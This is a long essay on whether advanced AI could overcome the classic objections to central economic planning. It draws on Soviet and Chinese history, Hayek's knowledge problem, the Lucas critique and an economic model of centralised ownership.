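Soviet reformers disagreed about what to compute. Francis Spufford's historical novel *Red Plenty* depicts two camps in the 1960s. Viktor Glushkov wanted a vast computer system to direct the physical economy without money. Kantorovich's circle wanted planners to calculate shadow prices, set official prices to match, and then let enterprises buy and sell as they wished within their budgets. In an essay on the novel, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) judges that optimal planning never came close to being put into practice, because strong forces blocked it.

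Soviet prices often rewarded waste. Maltsev explains that the authorities set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so the more it spent, the more it earned. Under shadow prices, an enterprise that wasted a scarce material would have looked worse. The failure of the Soviet economy is therefore strong evidence against the planning it had, but weak evidence about optimal planning, which nobody tried on a national scale. That nobody tried it may itself be a warning that governments don't use good calculations even when they are available.

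Even the specialists who used mathematical methods spent little of their time computing. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes one researcher who complained of spending 90 per cent of their time cleaning the data.

### How long the calculation takes

Shalizi's essay asks whether a modern computer could have done the job. The best general methods for linear programming need a number of steps roughly proportional to

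(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error that the planner will tolerate. If the constraints grow along with the quantities, the number of steps grows like n^3.5. A problem a thousand times bigger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, according to the economist Alec Nove, whom Shalizi cites. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities, and computing it would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

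Shalizi rejects several ways of making the calculation easier. Accepting a rougher answer saves almost no computation, because the tolerated error enters the formula for computing time only through a logarithm. As far as anyone knew, calculating just the shadow prices, as Kantorovich's circle hoped to do, was as hard as calculating the whole plan. Splitting the economy into parts that planners could solve separately would make the calculation far easier, but every part draws on the same supply of labour. Planners who ignored such links would end up with something much like separate firms.

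Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, had reached the opposite conclusion two decades earlier. They proposed labour time as the common unit, with consumers' choices guiding how much of each product to make. They argued that the computers already available in the West could do the calculations with efficient algorithms.

The two estimates differ so much largely because they concern different problems. Adding up the labour in a product is much like balancing an input-output table. For example, a ton of coal might take 4 hours of direct work and a ton of iron 8, but the totals rise to 6 and 20 hours when the work that goes into their inputs is included. A computer can find these totals through repeated rounds of calculation, and each round takes little computation because most products directly use only a small fraction of all the others.

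If each of Shalizi's 12 billion quantities had 100 direct inputs, ninety rounds would take about 108 trillion multiplications. A machine doing a billion a second would finish in 30 hours, although it would need a lot of memory to hold the table.

Planners who use this shortcut lose a sound way to choose between methods. If the state farm counted only labour, it would always prefer the quick method, which takes half as many weeks of labour per ton. It would run out of land at 50 tons, with 60 weeks of labour to spare, when it could have grown 60 tons. Mises long ago raised the same objection about scarce materials. Cottrell and Cockshott still defend labour time as a rational unit. Planners could add a charge for land, but to find the right charge they would have to solve the linear programme after all.

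Cottrell and Cockshott also questioned whether planning needs a common unit at all. A butterfly does no arithmetic when it weighs the energy it spends against the nectar it may find, and they suggested that neural networks, then a young technology, might one day plan similarly. Today's AI systems are neural networks, but developers usually train them to raise or lower a single score, which reintroduces something like a common unit.

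Computers have improved a great deal since both estimates. Fernández Salguero balanced an artificial economy of 2,600 sectors in ninety rounds, which took 0.0081 seconds. That economy was unusually simple, since the average sector bought from little more than one other. Still, the paper's conclusion that the size of the table is no longer the main difficulty seems right.

The full optimisation is harder, but it no longer looks hopeless. The fastest supercomputers do more than a billion billion operations a second, perhaps ten million times as many as a 2012 desktop. In theory, that speed would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about an hour, or to about a week if his estimate started from three minutes instead of a generous one second. In practice it would take longer, because these methods don't divide neatly among many processors.

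Fixed costs are a harder problem. Linear programming requires that a mixture of any two workable plans also be workable. If one plan includes a daily flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk and another includes none, a mixture of the two calls for half an aeroplane. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, and Shalizi points out that no general method solves them efficiently. Real economies are full of them, because every factory, railway and piece of software costs a lot before it produces anything. Even a very capable AI system might therefore be unable to prove that its plan was the best. The standard proofs that markets are efficient also fail under these conditions, so this is a weak argument for markets. A government choosing between the two would also care more about whether the plan was good than whether it was perfect.

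### A simulated contest

In Fernández Salguero's simulation, a computerised planner beat two markets, as one might expect if computing is no longer the barrier. In the five artificial economies held back for testing, the planner's mean loss was 0.1100, against 0.2697 for the better of the two markets. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the better market left 67 per cent.

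Fernández Salguero nevertheless declines to call this a victory for planning. The program placed firms at random, which left 40.7 per cent of sectors in a representative economy without one, and no firm could move into an empty sector, however profitable. The planner set a production target for every sector and had a rule to bring essential supplies up to at least 94 per cent of demand where capacity allowed. Unmet essential demand was also one of the main measures in the scoring. The markets had no such supply rule, though rationing or emergency reserves could have provided one.

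The scoring favored the planner in another way besides fixing its rights violations at zero. The program compared the planner's total output with what households wanted, so in the coal and iron example it would count the 60 tons of coal used by the ironworks as if families could burn them. The test economies were also not very new, since four of the five were of types the study had already used.

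For the calculation debate, the most important flaw is that only the planner used the production network. The firms never bought inputs from one another, so a simulated ironworks could make iron without buying coal. Mises's argument was about the prices of production goods, which were not traded in the simulation, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

### If computation were free

If an AI system could solve any planning problem instantly and at no cost, the objection that there are too many equations would disappear. So would the claim that land, labour and machines can have no common measure unless separate owners trade them, although Barone and Kantorovich had undermined that claim without fast computers. These two points make up most of what people usually take the old objection to be. The economist Duncan Foley, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, thinks computers have more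 or less answered Mises.

Boettke and colleagues, who belong to the same Austrian school of economics as Mises, think this misses his point. On their reading, the market does more than solve equations. An owner who uses resources badly loses money, and the loss exposes a mistake that nobody had noticed. Don Lavoie, the historian of the debate whose account they largely follow, argued that planners could not even set up the equations, so solving them was never the problem. Cottrell and Cockshott call this the revised version of the debate. They reply that computing does matter and that Mises's challenge can be answered.

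The revised version fits what Mises wrote about a changing economy better than his stronger claim that there can be no prices without owners. It also weakens his conclusion. If the difficulty is getting the right figures, planning is possible in principle, and its quality depends on how good the figures are and how quickly planners can correct them. Unlimited computation would partly help, because planners could recalculate every day, test the plan against thousands of possible errors, and find out which figures affect it most.

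But they would still need to learn that a figure was wrong. Suppose part of the state farm floods, so the quick method takes 2.5 hectares per ton instead of 2. The plan for 60 tons would then need 120 hectares, and the farm has 100. The shadow prices would also be wrong, because a hectare is really worth a quarter of a ton rather than a third, and a week of labour is worth slightly more than the farm had thought. At the correct prices, the inputs for the second engineer's method come to 0.84 tons instead of 1.08, so the farm has turned down a method it should have adopted. The arithmetic was right, so a faster computer would have produced the same plan.

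## Knowledge that planners do not have

Somebody on the state farm knew about the flood, even if the planners did not. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that planners are always in this position, because the facts they need are scattered among many people, each of whom knows only a few.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek granted that if one mind had all the facts about people's preferences and the available means, the best plan would follow by logic. But he thought that economists who start from such "given" data assume away the problem of how anyone would get the data. In the terms used earlier, they take the data, d, as known and look for the best plan, x.

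When Hayek wrote about the knowledge that planners lack, he meant mainly knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are sailing half empty, and someone in a workshop knows that a machine is idle. He thought this kind of knowledge was as useful to society as knowing a better production technique.

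1. Using resources well requires facts about what is available, what people could make from it and what they want most.
2. Many of these facts concern a particular time and place, and only the people there know them.
3. The facts keep changing, so learning them once is not enough.
4. A central authority could receive them only as statistics, which officials compile by lumping together things that differ in location and quality.
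5. People on the spot can act at once on what they know, but they also need to know how scarce things are elsewhere.
6. They can learn this from prices without knowing the reasons.

Therefore a society makes fuller use of its knowledge when many people plan separately, guided by prices, than when one authority plans for everyone.

Hayek illustrated the last premise with tin. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, so a canning firm uses less of it or switches to another material, and the makers of that material expand. Tens of thousands of people economise on tin, though hardly any of them have heard of the mine. Hayek didn't think this worked perfectly, and he noted that it works less well when prices are rigid.

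Hayek wrote that the choice between central and decentralised planning depends on whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to one authority or to give separate people the little extra they need. Better technology could therefore change the answer. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, similarly argue that today's Austrian economists, who tend to regard the debate as won, underestimate how much their case depends on the state of computing.

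How much AI changes the comparison depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts are recorded but scattered. Others are unrecorded, though someone could write them down. People also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully put into words. Some knowledge a planner would want doesn't exist yet, because people create it by trying things.

### Scattered records and unrecorded facts

Today the shipper's knowledge is mostly on record. Hauliers' booking systems show where each lorry is going and how full it is, but thousands of firms hold these records separately. An AI system with access to them all could match spare space to waiting cargo better than any individual shipper. Something similar has already happened in retail. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) points out that Walmart's head office, with detailed data from its tills, can know more than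 a local shopkeeper about spare stock or a customer's favourite ice cream. The main obstacles to pooling this kind of knowledge are legal and commercial. For example, a haulier may not want rivals to see its bookings.

An unrecorded fact can be just as simple. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay defending markets, gives the example of a farmer who knows that one field drains badly in its south-east corner. He could explain this in a sentence, and a soil sensor could detect it without him. Hayek's fourth premise is now much weaker, because an AI system can take in the farmer's sentence without first turning it into a statistic.

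A farmer knows thousands of small facts about his land and neighbours, such as which gate sticks and who will lend a pump. Most of them never matter, and he couldn't list them if asked, but he remembers the one he needs when it starts to rain. A planner who interviewed every farmer in January would collect many facts that never matter and still not learn who will lend a pump.

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, explains that searching harder may not help, because people can plan a search only for what they know they lack. For example, someone who needs to speak to a colleague wastes time looking for her telephone number if he doesn't realize that she is already in the room, or that she is the wrong person to ask. A central planner is worse placed than most, because any of millions of people could have the missing fact.

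AI could solve part of this problem. Each farmer could have an AI assistant that tracks the farm's work and has access to the plan's requirements. When the rain came, the assistant could report the flooded corner and ask about the pump, so nobody would have to think of the question in January. This would give central planners far more unrecorded knowledge than any census, as long as farmers were willing to talk freely in front of the assistant.

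### Skills that people cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain the physics. Scott's practical knowledge, or mētis, overlaps with tacit knowledge but is broader, because it also includes things people can describe, such as the farmer's wet corner. Howes (2020), in *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery, Use and Transmission of Knowledge*, applies the idea of tacit knowledge to firms, where people's familiarity with colleagues and customers may never be put into words.

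A machine can learn a skill from examples even if the people who have it cannot describe it, so tacit knowledge no longer looks like a firm limit on planning. Polanyi wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe AI systems that pick up experts' rules of thumb from transcripts and records of their eye movements.

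The Cosmos Institute concedes the point about driving but thinks that judging people is different. In its example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks her to extend a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his behaviour at earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues afterwards. The Institute accepts that a system might learn to detect the same cues from video. But it objects that somebody has to choose what to record, that the manager's own questions shape the conversation, and that having her reputation at stake sharpens her attention.

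These reasons suggest the task will be hard, but they don't show that it is impossible. The manager's attention is selective too. A bank could answer much of the question by comparing her decisions with the system's and counting the bad loans. There are plenty of past loans with known results to learn from.

A sweeping plan would make such learning harder. If it rewrote bankruptcy law and moved half the town's employers, lenders would have no record of loans made under the new conditions, so somebody would have to lend and see what happened. If the plan also replaced every bank manager with the same AI system, there would be no independent judgements to compare with the system's.

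### Facts that do not exist yet

Hayek later emphasized discovery more. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he observed that it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew who would win. He thought market competition was similarly useful because it uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. People can't give a government agency a full list of their skills, since they find out what they can do only when they see what others will pay for.

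The Cosmos Institute discusses the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. But Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Perhaps millions of people would already have enjoyed listening to music on a train, but they didn't know it, so they couldn't have reported it in a survey.

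Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows an everyday example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people can't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water if asked out of the blue. They decide when they reach a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day and see a can for $1.49. This example is less convincing than the Walkman, because a planner needs to know only how many cans to send to the café. Davidson accepts that an AI system could forecast that number from the weather and past sales.

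Kirzner's own work is about how people notice opportunities. In one of his stories, retold by the Cosmos Institute, the mother of a teething child buys a toy for five dollars and then sees that it is just marbles in a plastic container. She could have made it in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had every fact she needed but hadn't thought to combine them. *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process* (Kirzner, 1997) distinguishes such discoveries from deliberate search, because nobody had suspected there was anything to find.

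An AI system might be very good at this kind of noticing. If the mother had asked one how to soothe a child with things from her kitchen, it could well have suggested the marbles. But in 1978, before the Walkman went on sale, an AI system could only have guessed how well the Walkman would sell, and Sony would still have had to make some to find out.

### A model of central and local control

AI can therefore move a good deal of knowledge that used to stay with the people who had it. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled how this affects who owns assets within firms. Their model can describe a chain of two cafés with a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds.

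The division follows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It pays each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined in random order. Managers can work with headquarters or alone, but not directly with each other. Half the time a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what he can produce alone. One time in six he joins when only headquarters is there, and one time in three he completes the whole group. His reward for a little extra effort is therefore

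1/3 × the gain to the whole group
+ 1/6 × the gain when he works only with headquarters
+ 1/2 × the gain when he works alone.

If headquarters owns the cafés, the manager can produce nothing alone, so he loses the last term. But headquarters can now coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the middle term by λ, the gain from coordination. If he owns his café, he keeps the last term, which is α times the uncoordinated middle gain. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures local autonomy. The whole-group term is the same either way, so central ownership gives him the stronger incentive if

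λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.2, λ has to be above 1.6. Headquarters' own incentives are at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so a λ above 1.6 is enough to make central ownership better.

The result changes if each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which he cannot pass on. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café is useless to it, so the coordination gain disappears from the middle term. The manager still loses the last term if headquarters owns his café. Local ownership is therefore always better in this case, which formally proves Hayek's conclusion.

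In the model, AI favours the centre in two ways. It makes the manager's knowledge transferable, so headquarters can own both the café and the know-how, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. It also increases the number of cafés that headquarters can handle. Suppose there are N cafés but headquarters can process information about only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

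λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2. If headquarters can process only 10 cafés, λ must exceed about 12.0, because the gains from those 10 must make up for the 90 that it owns but cannot process. If AI lets it process all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.2.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when λ falls short, for example if headquarters' own effort matters a lot. The model also compares only full central ownership with full local ownership. In practice, a headquarters that could handle 10 cafés might buy just those 10, which as a separate chain would need a λ of only about 1.2. The drop from 12.0 therefore makes the change look more sudden than it would probably be.

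Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some early support for the model in retail. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies instructed each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. A co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This rise fits the model, but mergers and cheap imports could also have caused it, and most of it came before the kind of AI the model is about.

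### From firms to governments

A café chain also has help that a national planner would lack. It can look up market prices for flour, ovens and rent, and it loses customers to rivals if its plan is bad. Its managers agreed to the arrangement and can resign. Davidson draws on the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that firms can plan only because outside markets set prices for what they use and make. A single firm that owned everything would have no such prices. Shadow prices could partly replace them, but only if the figures behind them were right.

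Davidson's historical example is General Motors. By the early 1920s the company had set up elaborate central controls, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures for how many cars it was selling. Its president, Alfred Sloan, hurriedly ordered reports from dealers and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that planning inside a firm needs information from the outside market. But the example also supports the opposing view, since Sloan responded to the problem by collecting better data.

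In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that a model of firms supports such large conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He also argues that AI can move knowledge from the center to local businesses. In many franchises, headquarters has the tacit skills in marketing and supply chains, while the local outlet follows a manual. With AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain, and might no longer need headquarters.

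In the model's terms, this would raise α. If AI raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ in a fully processed chain of 100 cafés would rise from about 1.2 to about 1.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can become transferable too, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where coordination matters most. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI is raising α or λ faster. Coordination also may not require central ownership. Goldfarb points to Shopify, which gives small sellers tools for payments and logistics but leaves business decisions to them.

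Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list several forces against centralisation. AI systems may do badly in rare situations with little data, a weakness the economists expect to shrink. A distant controller may respond too slowly, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot even when a machine would do as well.

They add that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence, when it helps to react quickly to local information. They are thinking of the transition to advanced AI, but a sweeping plan would also create turbulence. While planners were moving employers and rewriting laws, their information would go out of date fastest, so they would most need local judgement at the same time as they were taking decisions away from local people.

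### The Austrian reply

Many Austrian economists think that treating the problem as one of moving knowledge misses the point. Boettke and Candela argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that better computing cannot replace discovery through competition. Davidson distinguishes information, which already exists and AI collects very well, from knowledge, which people create by acting in a particular situation. The Cosmos Institute concludes that there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured", and that a plan would destroy the system the planner needed to model.

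Part of this reply is a claim about what AI cannot do, and that claim has become less plausible. Davidson relied on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, and concluded that AI could not think outside the box because "the AI is the box". That conclusion is hard to defend now that AI systems have produced new results in mathematics. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, likewise argues that AI cannot recreate the entrepreneurs whom planning would eliminate. That may be true, but it needs an argument that would still hold if AI became much better.

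Lavoie, who had a degree in computer science, made this argument about supercomputers in 1985. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he wrote that even if they surpassed people in every mental power, they would achieve more by competing than by following a single plan. In his view, prices are informative because rival bidders stake their own wealth on different guesses about the future, and a single planner, however clever, has no rivals to bid against.

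A good but odd idea is more likely to find backing when rival investors judge it independently. Suppose each investor has a 10 per cent chance of seeing its merit. If twenty judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if twenty state investment offices consult the same AI system and all get the same answer, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

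An AI system with a 90 per cent chance of spotting the idea would, by the same calculation, do slightly better alone than the twenty investors. It might also waste less money, since twenty independent investors back plenty of bad ideas too. Hayek admitted that competition is a costly way to discover things. He also said that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one computer, though he knew of no way to get it there.

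The size of competition's advantage remains uncertain. Hayek thought nobody could test it directly, because a tester would have to know in advance what there was to discover. He relied instead on history, in which societies that used competition had discovered more. That history is real evidence, but none of the planners in it had advanced AI. Some discoveries are also unwelcome, and *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that competition in innovation is a mixed blessing because its consequences are so unpredictable.

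Markets could also lose their advantage. In a Project Syndicate column, the economist Daron Acemoglu warns that a large share of humanity may end up getting its information from the same AI model. If twenty private investors all asked that model about the odd idea, they would do no better than the twenty state offices.

### Whether a planner could experiment

A government can run experiments. To find out whether shops should open on Sundays, an AI planner could pick fifty towns at random, change the rule there and compare them with fifty others. In some ways it would do this better than a market, because firms often keep their results secret and rarely choose trial sites at random. A planner could publish all its results, including the failures.

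Kirzner's telephone example still applies, because the planner has to think of Sunday opening before testing it. An AI system could think of far more possibilities than a committee, and could try some that it expected to fail. But trials use up steel, shop space and people's time, so it could test only a small fraction of those possibilities and would have to choose which ones by its own judgement. If it had relied on Sony's surveys, it probably would not have chosen to try the Walkman.

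A better method is to fund other people's guesses. The government could give each of ten thousand teams a budget and let them try anything without approval. It could then give more money to the teams whose products people bought and stop funding the rest. This would reproduce much of what Hayek and Kirzner valued in competition without requiring private ownership. The teams could use different AI systems so they didn't all make the same mistakes.

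It would also be less sweeping, because the government couldn't specify in advance what the teams would make or how much steel they would need, and would have to adjust the rest of the plan to whatever they discovered. Morita ran Sony and overruled others in the company, so he wasn't a humble man on the spot. But he needed nobody's permission outside Sony, and Sony would have borne most of the loss if he had been wrong. A planner who wants such discoveries has to let people act on ideas that the planner would reject based on its own calculations.

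### Planning an economy full of AI agents

Firms and households will have AI too, not just planners. They can use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to buy, sell, negotiate and design products. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that such machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay in the same place.

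They mention it only in passing and don't measure it, but their formula illustrates how it would work. With 100 units, of which headquarters can process 10, λ has to exceed about 12.0. Suppose AI allows headquarters to process 100 units, but also increases the total to 1,000. The threshold is still about 12.0, because it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the number of units (N) to the number headquarters can process (K), so the planner gains nothing from being able to process ten times as many.

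Keeping track of an economy could become harder for a planner as the number of agents grows. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand can form 499,500. If the planner had to follow every possible dealing between two agents, ten times as many agents would mean about a hundred times as much work. Agents can also invent new contracts and products in an afternoon, so the planner's information about the economy would go out of date sooner.

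But most pairs of agents will never deal with each other, so a planner can ignore those pairs. Agents also leave better records than people do. A government could require them to log every offer in a standard format, which no shopkeeper could do by hand. If many agents ran on the same underlying model, the planner could run a copy and see how it responded to a proposed rule. Reproducing exactly what all the agents would do might take about as much computing power as they use together, but a rough forecast would take far less and would be enough for many decisions.

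It isn't clear whether the planner or the agents would gain faster, and the answer probably depends on how much of the agents' work is routine. A planner could easily follow a million agents reordering flour, but a thousand agents looking for profitable gaps in its rules could defeat it, because each new rule would give them new gaps to look for.

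## How people respond to being planned for

A planner's information can also go wrong because people know how the planner will use it. Suppose a plan pays farmers for wheat by weight. Some farmers will switch from flax to wheat, perhaps far more than the planner expected. Some will deliver damp grain because water adds weight, and others will deliver ten tons and report twelve.

The switch from flax illustrates the Lucas critique: patterns found in past data can stop holding when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. The damp grain illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target. The false entry of twelve tons is misreporting. These problems need different remedies. An inspector with a weighbridge would catch the false entry but not the damp grain. A moisture meter would catch the damp grain but wouldn't relieve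 a flax shortage.

### Adjusting to the policy

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models to advise governments. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), summarised the models in one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

In the models economists used to compare policies, next year's economy depended on this year's, on policy and other outside influences, on chance, and on a set of numbers that summed up how people behave. Economists estimated these numbers from past data and held them fixed when they changed the policy. Lucas objected that the numbers reflect people's own decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the numbers too.

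His simplest example is household spending. In a theory of Milton Friedman's, people spend a steady fraction, k, of the income they expect to last, and mostly ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who compares spending with income will then find that out of each extra pound people spend

k × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

If households spend 90% of their lasting income (k is 0.9), and lasting income has eight times the variance of temporary income, the data will show them spending about 80p of each extra pound. A planner with decades of such data would expect a household to spend £800 of a one-off £1,000 bonus. But on this theory, a household that knows the bonus won't come again would treat it as savings that yield about £50 a year, and spend about £45 of that each year. Real households spend more of a windfall than the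 theory predicts. Still, the 80p figure depended on the old pattern of incomes as much as on the households themselves.

Lucas expected the models' short-term forecasts to improve further, because forecasters kept re-estimating their parameters and people's habits usually drift slowly. But he argued that this short-term accuracy had no bearing on whether the models could predict the effects of an untried policy. Similarly, an AI system that forecasts next month's bread sales to within 1 per cent may be unable to predict sales after a land reform.

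The critique shows that patterns can break, but not which ones will or by how much. Some Keynesian economists later looked for such breaks in the data and concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* set out an early remedy, which was to let people's expectations respond inside the model, and applied it to two American models of the time. The remedy depends on knowing how people form expectations, and the paper assumed they do this rationally. That assumption may be accurate enough for a small change in the money supply. But if a plan overhauls taxes, land ownership and the courts all at once, people have many more expectations to revise and little experience to guide them.

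### Working to the measure

A Soviet factory director whose monthly output fell 1 per cent short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and occasionally as much as 200 per cent. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) used once-secret court and party records to study how managers responded.

The best-known scandal involved both Goodhart's law and misreporting. In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. The province of Riazan promised huge increases, and other provinces followed. Farms slaughtered their stock, including horses, on a massive scale. They really did deliver this meat, but the delivery figures no longer indicated how much the country could keep producing. Officials also counted the same meat several times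 as it moved between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. Riazan's party secretary shot himself when the affair became public in 1961.

In the last days of 1960, officials in the city of Cheliabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and in some cases roofs. Repairing the homes they had accepted the year before cost 11 million roubles.

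Harrison studied faked output in 59 Soviet trials from 1946 and 1947 and in 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the files gave enough detail, the faked output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases. These figures cover only frauds that somebody caught and recorded, probably the more serious ones, so they don't measure how much of all Soviet output was faked. Emigrants interviewed by earlier researchers thought small deceptions were common and big ones rare.

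Alec Nove suggested that Soviet managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another. If so, the growth figures would be roughly right even though the totals were too high, and a planner who knew that every factory overstated its output by 20 per cent could divide by 1.2. But Harrison's party cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the sums were larger in years with more cases. That fits an older suspicion that managers padded most when their targets were hardest to meet. If they did, planners couldn't correct the figures by dividing by a fixed number, because the overstatement would change with the plan.

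The Hungarian economist János Kornai described another weakness, which he called the soft budget constraint. A socialist enterprise that lost money could expect the state to rescue it with a subsidy, easy credit or a lower tax bill, so its manager had little reason to economise on fuel or steel. He also had a strong incentive to ask for more than he needed, because running out would stop production and cost him his bonus, while the state would in effect pay for any surplus. Harrison found managers hiding spare equipment, materials and workers for such emergencies.

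### Reporting what it pays to report

Suppose ten factories each need 90 units of fuel, and the planner has 900 units to share out in proportion to the need each manager reports. If every manager tells the truth, each factory gets 90. If one manager instead reports 135, total reported need rises to 945, so that factory gets 900 × 135/945, or about 129 units, and each of the others gets about 86. The planner has calculated correctly, and the rule works when reports are true, but it gives managers a reason to exaggerate their needs.

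Honest managers will soon start padding their figures too. A manager who wants only the 90 units her factory needs now has to report 95 to get them. If all ten eventually report 135, each receives 90 again, but the reports have become useless because a factory whose need really rises to 135 will file the same report as the others.

A farmer whose AI assistant reports to the planner may stop mentioning his spare pump once he learns that its reports affect his quota. But AI systems could compare invoices, deliveries and electricity use, and would probably catch many more frauds than Soviet investigators did. Such checks work less well when the people who keep those records help hide the fraud.

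Soviet factories often falsely reported that they had met their plans. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its plan for August 1943, though it didn't finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's tanks to build. The provincial party secretary could have exposed the factory, but he gave it five days to catch up quietly. It reported 100.3 per cent fulfilment and won third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the fraud probably came out because the workers, who knew the truth, grumbled about the prize.

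### China's grain reports

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake British industry within fifteen years. The government merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farmers into industry. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The highest reported wheat yield rose from about 15 tons per hectare on 8 June to about 64 on 22 September, and one report from Guangdong claimed about 450 tons of rice per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that overstated their grain output that year, by between 13 per cent in Jilin and 308 per cent in Shandong.

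China's leaders knew the figures were inflated and tried to correct for it. The vice premier in charge of agriculture estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, which he thought was cautious, and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. Believing it had a surplus, the government cut the area sown with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959 and exported a record 4.16 million tons. Output fell by 15 per cent that year, yet the state took at least 10 per cent more grain than the year before.

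According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, the state also raised the grain tax from 20 to 28 per cent of the harvest that communes reported. A commune that harvested 100 tons and reported 200, an exaggeration typical of Sichuan, would have owed 56 tons. Meng, Qian and Yared (2014) report in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million.

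Fan and colleagues worked out who knew about the famine by comparing two flows of grain. The central government decided how much to take from each province, and provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages. By 1959 provincial officials were already selling back more where the famine was worse, but the central government did not start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961.

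Meng and colleagues argue instead that the state's grain quotas were too inflexible to adjust to a bad harvest, which would explain why more people died in areas that grew more food per head. Such quotas could cause a famine even if no one lied. But Fan and colleagues point out that the quotas had been flexible before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state cut its purchases there from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million. The quotas stopped adjusting to the harvests only in 1959 and 1960, when the reports were false. Both explanations may be partly right.

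The Great Leap Forward was a bad plan even apart from the false reports, because its farming methods were unsound. Officials sent out pamphlets telling farmers to sow too much seed, plough too deep and use too much fertiliser. Some farmers had to pour all their seed grain into a hole the size of a swimming pool. Farmers also melted down their tools in backyard furnaces, which produced useless lumps of iron.

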